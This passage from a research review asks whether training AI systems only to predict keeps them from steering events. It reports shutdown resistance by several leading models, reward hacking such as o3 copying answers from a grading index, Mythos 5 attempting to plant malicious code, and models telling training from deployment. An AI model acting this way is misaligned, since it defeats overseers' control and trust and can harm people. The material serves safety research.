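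Byrnes found this convincing for a robot that runs a factory. The robot has to negotiate with suppliers, find substitutes for missing materials and repair itself, so it needs to plan in the real world whatever its aim. The simplest model that does the job might combine this planning ability with a very simple aim, such as turning every pixel of its camera white. It would still work hard in training if it realised that good work would help it reach its aim later.

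But a predictor trained on recorded answers does not have to negotiate or repair anything. Byrnes therefore thought that a model with no ability to plan in the real world would predict equally well and be simpler. He anticipated the objection that this ability adds no complexity, because it comes with skills that prediction needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching through strategies. Hubinger confirmed that this was basically his objection. Byrnes disagreed, but was not very certain.

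The dispute is therefore about how much real-world planning adds to the length of a model's description. Suppose each extra bit halves a model's prior probability. If real-world planning takes 20 extra bits, models without it start out about a million times as probable as models with it. If real-world planning takes no extra bits, and restricting planning to the model's internal computation takes 5, models that can plan in the real world start out 32 times as probable as models with the restriction.

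A general forecaster is closer to the factory robot than Byrnes's reply suggests. To predict whether a company will survive a strike, it has to work out what the managers could do and which option would serve them best. This requires real-world planning on their behalf, so the forecaster would probably already have much of the ability to plan for itself. It still does not need an aim of its own. A deceptive forecaster would also have to work out that accurate forecasts served its aim, a step an ordinary forecaster can skip.

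Researchers could test part of this directly by training a predictor on fixed data, finding the internal features it uses when it plans, and switching them off. If its predictions about people became much worse, it would be using the same machinery to plan and to predict people, as Hubinger expects. They could also measure how many examples it takes to turn the predictor into a competent planner. If a handful were enough, the predictor must already have had most of the ability. Neither experiment would show whether the predictor has an aim. To find that out, researchers would have to vary an answer's effects on the outside world, as in the test where the owner of a password offers to change it to match the predictor's guess.

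The result would also matter for LawZero's safety bound, because if outside aims made networks simpler, a preference for simple networks could make dangerous Predictors more common during training.

### What models know about their own behaviour

To weigh the effects of its answers, a system needs to know something about itself, beginning with what it is likely to say. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models know things about their own behaviour that another model could not learn from examples of that behaviour. One question was "What would be the second character of your output?" Another was whether the model would have chosen the option that made more money. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

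Before any special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The team then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. On new kinds of task, a Llama model with 70 billion weights predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap.

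The team also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another company's model, without telling it how its behaviour had changed. Where the old and new behaviour differed, GPT-4o predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suspect that the models work out their likely answer internally and then identify the property they were asked about.

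This self-knowledge was narrow. The models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, and the training did not consistently improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

A predictor that reviews a written draft does not need to predict its own behaviour, because the draft already contains its answer. Predicting its own behaviour matters more when the answer depends on what other copies of the system will tell other people. Models in the experiments were not asked to predict the effects of their answers.

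### Whether a model can tell that it is being trained

A predictor that made the review error only in real use would also have to recognise real use. One possible cue is dropout, the training technique that LawZero's researchers tested alongside random noise. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) also investigated when models become able to locate a disturbed sentence. An Olmo model with 32 billion weights did better than chance after its initial training on text, before any training for conversation or tasks, so learning to predict text was apparently enough to produce some of the ability.

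The team also showed models a single sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. When nobody had, every model said yes at most 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% of the time for random noise.

Naming the type of disturbance without examples was much harder. Only two of the eight models, both from the Qwen family, became more accurate for both types as the disturbance grew stronger. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter", one of these two models correctly identified noise as jitter up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. This suggests that the model had connected its training text about these techniques with their effects on its own processing.

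According to their technical documentation, none of these models was trained with either disturbance, so they had no chance to learn to treat dropout as a sign of training. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a model trained with dropout might have a reason to learn this. If it preferred a different answer from the one its developers expected, it could give the expected answer in training to avoid correction, and its own answer later. This assumes that the model already has a preference to protect. The team also cites a 2026 report by Anthropic that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions", though this does not show that the models use dropout to do so.

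A developer can remove the dropout cue by training without dropout, as many already do. The dates in a forecasting question are harder to disguise. If a question concerns events later than anything the system learned about in training, its answer could not have been recorded during training. Training on records in date order would weaken this cue, because each new training question would also concern events later than anything the system had seen.

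### Hiding the predictor from itself

If knowing about itself could lead a predictor to weigh its own effects, a natural remedy is to keep it from learning that it exists. In 2019, Byrnes hoped to build a system that did not know it produced any output. But he could not see how to stop a capable system that had read about AI from inferring that it was an AI and that people probably used its answers.

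A system could give self-fulfilling answers even if it didn't know that its forecasts had any effect. In the strike example, the chance of a strike is 35% when the newspaper prints nothing, and 0.2 + 0.6*p* when it prints a forecast of *p*. Suppose the newspaper asks the system for a new forecast every day, and the system reads the news but doesn't know that the printed forecasts are its own. On the first day it says 35%. The next day it sees 35% in the newspaper, correctly predicts how dockworkers will react, and says 41%. Its next forecasts are 44.6%, 46.8% and 48.1%, approaching the fixed point of 50%.

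Two predictors can produce the same result together. Suppose each has complete information about the other and none about itself. If each repeatedly updates its forecast using the other's latest one, their forecasts can move towards a fixed point.

A single forecast can be enough if the system treats some other forecaster as nearly always right. Suppose a bank's customers trust that forecaster, and the system generates possible futures and keeps the most plausible. It rejects any future in which the forecaster is wrong. In the earlier bank example, this leaves the futures in which the forecaster announces a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run. A system that searched for the single most plausible future would avoid 60%, because the outcome is least certain after that announcement. Live-outcome scoring would reward the same choice, but here the choice comes from how the system searches, even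 if the developer never scored the system on a live event.

To avoid this, the developer can extend the counterfactual oracle by asking what would happen if everyone ignored the forecasts of this system and every other influential forecaster. That imagined world becomes less like the real one as banks, hospitals and newspapers rely more on forecasters.

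## Whether retrieval and tool use turn predicting into acting

A predictor can affect events through the forecasts it publishes, and one with tools can also affect them while it is still working on its answer.

A model calls a tool by writing the name of a program and an input. The scaffold then runs the program and adds the result to the model's context. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the point where prediction becomes control, because the model's words now cause events outside the model. The effect depends on the program, which may look up a date or send an email.

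### Learning to call tools from prediction loss

A developer can teach a model to use tools without rewarding it for completing tasks. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, used only the loss on ordinary web text and a handful of examples of each tool. They started from GPT-J, a text predictor with 6.7 billion weights, and gave it a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar that returned the current date. All five tools only supply information. The method has five steps:

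1. The model reads a few examples of tool calls and proposes calls at many points in the training text.
2. A program runs each call and records the result.
3. The program measures the model's loss on the next few words with no call, with the call alone, and with the call and its result.
4. It keeps the call if adding the result makes the loss lower, by at least a set threshold, than the better of the other two conditions.
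5. The team inserts the surviving calls into the text and gives the model ordinary next-word training on it.

One of the team's examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Suppose GPT-J gives "29" a probability of 0.02 without the calculator's result and 0.6 with it. The log loss on that token falls by ln 30, or about 3.4. The program uses a weighted average of the loss over five tokens, and the first token has a third of the weight, so the average falls by about 1.13 if the loss on the other four stays the same. With a threshold of 1, the program would keep the call. At that threshold, it kept 60,974 examples for Wikipedia search and 994 for the calculator.

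The comparison with the call alone matters because the wording of the call can contain a hint. If the call is "Is Paris the capital of France?", the word "Paris" may help the model predict the next word even if the tool returns nothing useful.

On three sets of statements with a missing fact to fill in, the trained model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5 to 19 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3, which has about 25 times as many weights. It called the question-answering system in 98.1% of cases, although no one had specified which tool to use.

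The model therefore learned to choose calls based on what they would return. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* selects thoughts in a similar way, but the model writes its thoughts itself, while the result of a call comes from outside the model. According to a theorem in *AGR* (2026), a tool helps a model that closely matches its training data only if the result adds information to the text so far. A calculator adds none, because 29% already follows from 400 and 1,400, but it helped GPT-J because GPT-J is bad at division. So tools can give a limited predictor new facts and do work that it cannot do reliably itself.

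### Rewarding searches one by one

Schick and colleagues' program filtered the calls once, and the model then learned to imitate the ones that passed. Many newer systems learn to search by trial and error, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes several. In Search-R1, the model alternates between reasoning and searching a frozen collection of documents, and it gets a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the recorded one. A related system, ReSearch, gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the recorded one.

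A single reward for the whole attempt doesn't distinguish a precise search from a vague one if both attempts end in the right answer. In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore reused a version of the Toolformer test. For each search, they measure the log-probability of the right answer given the documents it found, then subtract the average log-probability given documents found for other questions. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.6 with the real documents and 0.1 with each set of unrelated ones, the gain is ln 6, or about 1.8. Training uses this gain to make that query's words more or less likely. A model with 3 billion weights trained this way answered 43.0% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best method that scored only whole attempts.

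Liang and colleagues also reward the model's notes for containing the answer, so this is not quite prediction-only training. Their work shows how easily a reward based on prediction can have side effects. The model could get more reward by padding its queries when every word of a helpful query received the full bonus, so they divided the bonus by the query's length. The model could also stop searching altogether when unhelpful searches received the full penalty.

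These side effects stayed within the model's own searches because the documents came from a copy of Wikipedia saved in December 2018. The model's input may not show that a collection is fixed. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the instructions describe the tool as a search engine, but the scaffold connects it to a fixed document store. If a developer later connected the same model to a public search engine, its queries would reach other people's computers.

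### A calendar and a cancellation

Suppose a system has to predict whether Thursday's budget meeting will take place. It starts with a probability of 0.5, which gives an expected log loss of 0.69. If it reads the organiser's calendar, which is right nine times in ten, it can predict 0.9 when the calendar lists the meeting and 0.1 when it doesn't. Its expected loss then falls to −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33.

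The system could instead send everyone a message cancelling the meeting. If this works 99 times in 100, the system can predict a 1% chance of a meeting, with an expected loss of only 0.06.

Now suppose the developer trains the system on a meeting from last March. The scaffold provides the calendar as it stood the day before the meeting and a mock email program that marks every message as sent. The calendar is still just as useful for predicting whether the meeting took place, but no message can change whether it did.

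| What the system does | Live-outcome scoring | Fixed-data scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Uses no tool and predicts 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reads the calendar | 0.33 | **0.33** |
| Sends the cancellation and predicts 0.01 | **0.06** | 2.31 |
| Sends the cancellation and predicts 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Trial and error would teach the system to cancel meetings if it were trained on live outcomes. The message brings no advantage when the outcomes are recorded, and a system that relies on it does much worse.

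Fixed-data scoring does not penalise a system for sending messages. A system that reads the calendar, sends a cancellation and then ignores the cancellation when it predicts has an expected loss of 0.33, the same as one that only reads. If the system had learned from human text to send such messages, training might leave the habit in place. A small penalty for each tool call would discourage it, but would add a second term to the score. If the scoring program took its answers from a calendar that the system could edit, the outcome would no longer be fixed.

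### LawZero's rule for tools

Bengio and colleagues would allow a tool call only if it reduces error on the current question, its result enters the Predictor only as evidence, and it does not train the Predictor to steer the world through its calls. New documents must also go through contextualization, so a web page's claim enters as something its author said. A trained component may choose the calls, but its developers must define success as improving the training objective, *J*, not as producing some effect in the world.

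Reading the calendar fits the purpose of this rule. When forecasts are scored against live outcomes, sending the cancellation reduces error more than reading the calendar does, so reducing error is not enough. Sending the cancellation fails the second condition because it improves the forecast by changing the event, without revealing anything about it. Rewarding the system for sending it would violate the third condition.

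Defining success as improving *J* causes a problem even in the calendar example. *J* is zero when the Predictor's answers match the posterior, the right probability given the evidence it has. If that probability is 0.5 before anyone opens the calendar, an answer of 0.5 is already perfect by this measure, and opening the calendar cannot improve it. Taken literally, the definition covers calculations that bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, but not finding new evidence. A developer could instead measure success by the loss on recorded outcomes, as Schick and colleagues did. Reading the calendar would then count as an improvement of 0.37.

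Current search training meets part of the second condition. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes leaving retrieved text out of the training loss, so only the words the model wrote affect the update. Training then doesn't reward the model for reproducing the documents, but the model might still obey an instruction hidden in one of them, which contextualization is also meant to prevent.

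### Queries that other people can see

Some tool calls can both gather information and affect the outcome being predicted. To predict whether Thursday's meeting will happen, the system could ask the organiser, "Is the meeting still on?" or "Could we skip the meeting this week?" A reply to either would be informative, but the second question might prompt the organiser to cancel. If it lowered the chance of a meeting from 50% to 20%, the expected log loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.50 even if the organiser never replied. Live-outcome scoring would therefore favour the second question, and someone checking the log might see only a polite enquiry.

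The leading question would have no such advantage if the outcomes were already recorded. But any query to a live service can have unintended effects. If a widely used forecaster kept searching for signs that a particular bank was failing, and the search company published lists of popular searches, the bank's customers might panic.

Read strictly, LawZero's second condition would forbid that search, because the search does more than supply evidence. But it would also forbid almost every request to a live server, since each one leaves some trace. In practice, a developer would have to decide how much effect on the outside world to accept. The scaffold could search a stored copy of the web where possible. For other queries, it could use the Predictor to estimate the harm from sending them, as LawZero's guardrail does before releasing an answer.

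### Code with side effects

Programs are harder to classify as reading or writing because one program can do both. A script that simulates a company's finances may also overwrite a colleague's file. A developer can prevent most such side effects by running each script on an isolated machine and deleting the machine afterwards. If the files are kept, the system can use them when answering later questions, which gives it a memory that LawZero's Predictor is not supposed to have.

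Even a script that changes nothing can reduce the loss to almost zero if it can read the file containing the correct answers. Training would then favour looking for answer files over learning to forecast, even with fixed data. LawZero's three conditions do not clearly rule this out, because reading the file reduces error on the current question, supplies evidence and does not steer the world. Developers need a separate safeguard, such as keeping the answers where no tool can reach them.

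### Retrieval that chooses the next lesson

In 2019, Byrnes described a case in which a system's answer determines what it learns next. Researchers ask it to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is". They then train it on journal articles about whatever material it names, so that it can answer follow-up questions. If articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear, the system could make its future training text easier to predict by naming hematite.

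The possible gain is large. Suppose that, on the evidence, pyrite has a probability of 60% and hematite 40%, so naming hematite instead of pyrite lowers the log-probability by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the average loss per word is 4 for articles about pyrite and 3 for articles about hematite, the total loss on a 1,000-word article is 1,000 lower for hematite. Any score that added the two together would strongly favour hematite.

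Ordinary next-word training does not add the losses together, because it takes each article as given and does not reward the answer that led to it. Trial-and-error training on the total loss would add them, as would training several copies of the system and keeping the one with the lowest loss on its own articles, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Byrnes suggested finalizing the training data before training starts.

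LawZero's rule excludes the original example because articles that arrive after the answer cannot reduce error on the question. But Bengio and colleagues allow the next training run to include records of the current system's use. If one system looks up hematite ten times as often as pyrite and those documents go into the next dataset, its successor will learn more about hematite and may look it up still more often, even though nobody rewarded this drift. Their framework models the choice of what to record, which could help the Predictor allow for the imbalance. Developers could also choose new documents by a fixed rule instead of taking them from the search log.

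### The pressure toward more sensing and control

A system might also benefit from getting tools its developers have not supplied. In *Artificial Agency Program*, a research agenda for building curious AI agents, Csaky (2026) argues that a drive to predict better creates pressure for more sensing, memory, computing power and control. The proposed agent's reward is based on how much better its newer model predicts recent observations than its older one did, minus penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering. If poor sensors limit its learning, it gains by improving them. Csaky expects the agent to keep adding to these resources until the penalties outweigh the benefits. He also expects better prediction and greater control to go together in many settings, though not all.

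Part of this argument applies to any predictor. Suppose the system can consult further sources about the meeting, each independently right nine times in ten. Its expected loss falls from 0.33 with one source to 0.18 with two and 0.10 with three. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, more evidence never increases a consistent Bayesian's expected uncertainty, though misleading documents can confuse a real model. So even with recorded outcomes, training favours using more sources and computation where these help, which is part of the pressure Gwern described.

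The argument about control is harder to apply because Csaky rewards improvement rather than accuracy. Once a system has learned that its cancellations work, cancelling another meeting teaches it almost nothing, so a reward for improvement would push it towards unfamiliar experiments. A reward for live accuracy would instead keep it cancelling meetings. Neither incentive arises if the developer scores each question separately against a recorded answer, because the system then can't raise its score by learning for later questions or by making the outcome easier to predict.

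Such a predictor could still learn to seek access. Suppose the training environment includes a simulated office in which the system can request permission to read the organiser's inbox. Reading the inbox would improve its prediction, so even fixed-data scoring would reward the request. The request would serve only to get better evidence for the current question, but a habit of collecting permissions would also be useful to a system with harmful aims. LawZero's rule does not clearly forbid the request. A developer could avoid teaching the habit by having the scaffold set permissions that the system cannot change.

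Csaky lists results that would count against the argument, including a system getting better at prediction without getting better at control. A predictor trained on recorded questions with a fixed set of tools might well do this.

### Whether a predictor limited in this way could compete

LawZero would have the scaffold gather information for the Predictor, using rules that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues add that the training data would include records of past tool use, so the Predictor could forecast what a call would return. Before opening anything, the scaffold could then estimate that checking the calendar would reduce the expected loss by 0.37, while checking another source would reduce it by only 0.05.

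Readable rules can still be dangerous. If the scaffold ranked every available call by how much it would reduce the Predictor's uncertainty, the cancellation would come first, with a reduction of 0.64. A safer rule would rank calls by how much they reveal about what would happen if nobody made the call, and the cancellation would then score zero.

Restricting a forecaster to reading may not make its forecasts much worse. The commercial forecaster that Alexander tried spent its time going through websites. Models can also learn to search well from frozen collections of documents, although Liang and colleagues tested them on short factual questions, not long research projects. Another theorem in *AGR* shows that choosing tools to suit each situation is at least as effective as always using the same ones. LawZero's rule allows a trained component to make that choice, so a system can follow the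 rule and still adapt its tools to the situation.

The disadvantage is greater when the evidence does not exist yet, such as the results of a drug trial that nobody has run. Under LawZero's approach, people or the scaffold would have to decide whether to run the trial, and a competitor that designed and ran its own experiments might learn faster.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* leaves open whether keeping functions such as memory and the handling of uncertainty outside the model limits what a system can do. It expects developers to move more control inside the model anyway, unless something discourages them. Reinforcement learning on long series of tool calls teaches a model to choose its own tools, recover from errors and decide when to stop. The resulting system depends less on the details of its scaffold, but people have fewer places to inspect or block its decisions. Bengio and colleagues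 say their safety argument would not cover training the Predictor itself through interaction and feedback from its effects.

Developers could test whether preventing a model from acting during training makes it worse at forecasting. They could train one copy on recorded outcomes with read-only tools and another on live outcomes with tools that can change things, then test both, with read-only tools, on new events that neither could influence. If the second copy forecast no better, the ability to act during training would have added nothing to its forecasting skill.

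## What current reasoning models show

Deployed reasoning models almost never have training histories clean enough to compare two forecasters that differ only in how developers scored them. When a model trained on both prediction and task rewards cheats on a test, the cause could be the rewards, the reasoning or the text it learned to imitate. What a study shows about prediction-only training therefore depends largely on what the developers rewarded.

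### Models trained with task rewards

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far, by Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

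Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Telling the models that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them also worked, even though this would give a model trying to preserve itself the most cause to resist.

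The models mostly seem to have put their assigned task ahead of a conflicting warning. Training that rewards models for finishing tasks could plausibly cause this, and prediction-only training has no such reward. Thorstad also points out that this was one study of one low-stakes task.

Studies of reward hacking are more relevant to predictors. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step jobs that they could complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, while a program logged every command and file the model opened. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

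In one task, the model had to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed the files in its folder, found an index belonging to the grading program, and copied the answers from it in two calls. A predictor with tools could find its own answer file in the same way. Restricting the models' access and making similar changes to the environment cut the overall rate of shortcuts by 88% without reducing their success on the tasks.

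DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same base model as R1-Zero but took shortcuts only 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on demonstrations and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. The gap suggests that training after the base model matters a great deal, but it doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of reasoning, because R1-Zero also reasons at length. V3's training on demonstrations may also have discouraged shortcuts.

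A model can also take an action that it calls harmful when asked. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) says that the attempt caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. While acting, it frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

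This evidence is about an agent trained with task rewards, but it is also relevant to guardrail design. An accurate forecast of harm protects people only if something acts on it, and in LawZero's design, readable code does so. The result also gives a reason to ask about harm in a separate query, since the answer Mythos 5 gave when asked differed from the reasoning it used while pursuing the task.

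### The same model with and without reasoning

A cleaner way to measure the effect of reasoning is to compare the same model with and without it. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Think Before You Lie*, using dilemmas in which being honest has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either had to choose an option immediately or wrote out some reasoning first, usually 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

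Models that answered immediately favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning before answering made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. This pattern held for Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model, also became more honest with reasoning, but the amount of reasoning made little difference.

Yuan and colleagues found that rewording the dilemma, sampling a new response or adding noise to the model's internal activity reversed deceptive choices much more often than honest ones. They suggest that reasoning has a similar effect, moving the model away from unstable answers and towards stable ones. Persuasive arguments for honesty do not seem to be the main cause of the shift towards honest answers. Some of the shift appeared as soon as the prompt asked for reasoning, before the model had written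 any.

If this explanation is right, the benefit depends on which answers earlier training made stable. All these models had been trained for conversation, which probably favours honest advice. In a model whose stable answers were deceptive, reasoning might increase deception. The study also measured what models recommended to a user, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved over the course of its reasoning training. They looked for instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or deceiving overseers, which would help a model achieve almost any other aim. Their 76 test questions came from a benchmark that He and colleagues built in 2025 to study whether reinforcement learning makes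 language models more likely to pursue such goals. In one question, an AI organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend, and has to describe its plans, including any steps people might not notice. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed an instrumental goal.

| Stage of training | Responses showing instrumental goals |
|---|---|
| After training on demonstrations | 25.0% |
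| After training on preferred responses | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | **11.8%** |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program can check, as in maths and coding. For a maths problem with a recorded answer, this is close to prediction-only training, so the result is more relevant to the question than the shutdown study is. The rate fell by about three-quarters from its peak, whereas it should have kept rising if learning to reason towards correct answers steadily produced instrumental goals. In a version of the model with 32 billion weights, the rate also fell overall, starting at 35.5% and ending at 22.4%.

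These results warrant caution. Most of the early rise came from training on preferred responses, before reinforcement learning began. The peak was only six questions higher than the figure at that point, a difference that could easily be chance. Between the first version and the last, the behaviour disappeared on 13 questions and appeared on 3. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of responses on average. Alparslan and colleagues capped every response at 1,024 tokens. If later versions thought for longer, more of their responses may have been cut off before they described a plan, which would lower the rate without any change in disposition.

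Alparslan and colleagues add that training may have made such responses less likely without removing whatever produces them. Neither their study nor the one by Yuan and colleagues supports the idea that reasoning by itself makes models more deceptive or power-seeking. But both studies used models that had already learned from demonstrations how an assistant should behave.

### Models trained only on text

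Base models, which are trained only to predict text, avoid that problem. Tice and colleagues' small models often chose harmful actions after training on ordinary web text alone, but the results do not show whether reasoning would make such choices more or less common.

Base models are hard to test because their answers mainly show what they predict an AI would do in the situation described. Recent web text also includes a good deal of writing by chatbots trained with task rewards, and a new base model can pick up from it some of the habits those rewards produced.

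Thaman's comparison would be more informative if it included the base model that V3 and R1-Zero share. If the base model, like R1-Zero, took shortcuts in about 14% of runs, V3's training on demonstrations would have removed an existing tendency. If its rate was near zero, reinforcement learning would be the likely source of R1-Zero's shortcuts. But the base model might be unable to do the tasks at all, and then a low rate would mean little.

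Models trained with RLP would allow another test, because they began as base models and learned to think from prediction scores alone. The NVIDIA team tested them on maths and science. Asking them the instrumental-goal questions before and after RLP would show whether learning to think in order to predict better changes their answers.

### Forecasters trained on real outcomes

The existing systems closest to the predictor in the safety case are language models trained by reinforcement learning to forecast events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 14 billion weights, the same one that Dong and colleagues used for Reinforcement Pre-Training. They gave it yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, along with news headlines from before the forecast date. The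 reward was the negative Brier score, so the model earned more for a lower score. After training on 110,000 questions, most of them computer-generated, the median of seven forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.190 on new questions. The starting model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151.

Turtel and colleagues gave their model the evidence, so it did not learn to search. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model that writes its own queries, reads articles and runs Python code. It learned from 1,028 past events, forecasting most of them from several dates. For each date, the search tool returned only articles published by then. On new questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These figures are higher than Turtel and colleagues' because Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible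 answer. By their method, a forecast that gives every answer equal probability scores 0.771.

To see where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model found before and after training, then gave both sets to other models. Each of these models forecast slightly better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat its untrained version by about 0.06. Training therefore taught the model to choose searches for what they would contribute to a forecast, but most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately.

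Both teams scored forecasts against outcomes that were already recorded. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to scoring against live outcomes in *FutureWorld*. At eight each evening, their system gave three small models 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas would fall within a certain range. Each model made four attempts at every question and had to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The next evening, the system looked up the outcomes, computed Brier scores and updated the models. Over eight days, the models generally became more accurate and better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

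Han and colleagues' system stored the forecasts until the outcomes were known, so readers had little opportunity to react to them. The models could have affected events only through their searches, which would not change, for example, the weather in Dallas. If a developer published the forecasts and asked about strikes or bank runs, the same training loop would reward models for influencing events, which is why Bengio and colleagues rule out such training. Han and colleagues discuss other limitations, including the models' access to betting odds, but not whether forecasts could influence events.

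None of these three teams tested for steering in their main experiments. They measured accuracy and calibration, and Ye and colleagues also measured the quality of the evidence. None of them varied the consequences of releasing a forecast while keeping the evidence the same. The improved scores therefore show that this kind of training works, but leave open whether it also produces goal-directed dispositions.

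### Side effects of the forecasting score

The forecasters did develop some unwanted habits, most commonly overconfidence. In one of Turtel and colleagues' training runs, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

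A detail of the training arithmetic provides another explanation. A popular method called GRPO compares several responses to the same question. It subtracts their average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Ye and colleagues prove that the division shifts the probability that training aims for. With many responses per question, the new target for each outcome is proportional to

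*q* / (σ + ε)

where *q* is the outcome's true probability given the evidence, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome happens, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 0.7. Small differences between forecasts then affect the Brier score more than twice as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens, in the ratio 1.4 to 0.6. Dividing by the spread shrinks the lessons from failures by that ratio. Ignoring ε, the target for "yes" becomes

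(0.7/0.6) / (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4) ≈ 0.84

Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the same calculation gives a target of about 0.93, and the target keeps rising towards certainty. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but the method no longer optimises it. When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. Ye and colleagues likewise found that the division made probabilities worse while barely affecting how often the model's top answer was right.

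A forecaster that gains by making events more predictable will also exaggerate, so exaggeration in a model trained on live outcomes could be mistaken for a sign that the model is steering events. Researchers would first have to rule out the arithmetic as the cause.

Without the division, some of the responses from Turtel and colleagues' model mixed Chinese with English or broke down into fragments. Their scoring program therefore deducted points for gibberish and missing explanations, and could add points for good explanations. These changes made training more stable, but they also rewarded something other than the forecast, so the final model was not a pure case of prediction-only training, even apart from its starting point.

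Other side effects arise when the model finds easy ways to score well. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on questions that require both an answer and a probability. The model answered "Unknown" more often when trained with the Brier score alone. Adding a point for each correct answer reduced such responses to about 4%. The extra point depends only on the answer, so it doesn't reward the model for misstating its confidence. An honest "unknown" would be useful in LawZero's guardrail, so whether this habit is a fault depends on the system's purpose.

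In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. In one reinforcement learning run, the model cut its reasoning to nine tokens and still received rewards. Mule and colleagues call this reward hacking because they wanted explanations. By the standard of prediction-only training it is harmless, because only the prediction is scored. Their most accurate model gave no reasoning and was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 71.35% for the best model that gave reasoning.

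Scores based on predicting text can have loopholes too. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one model writes a forecast of how a mathematical passage continues. A program inserts the forecast into a second model's prompt and measures the probability that the second model then assigns to the real continuation. The first model could raise that probability without forecasting anything, by copying the expected format or filling the prompt with related material. The paper tests the score for these loopholes but does not train a model on it, so it does not show how often a model would find them.

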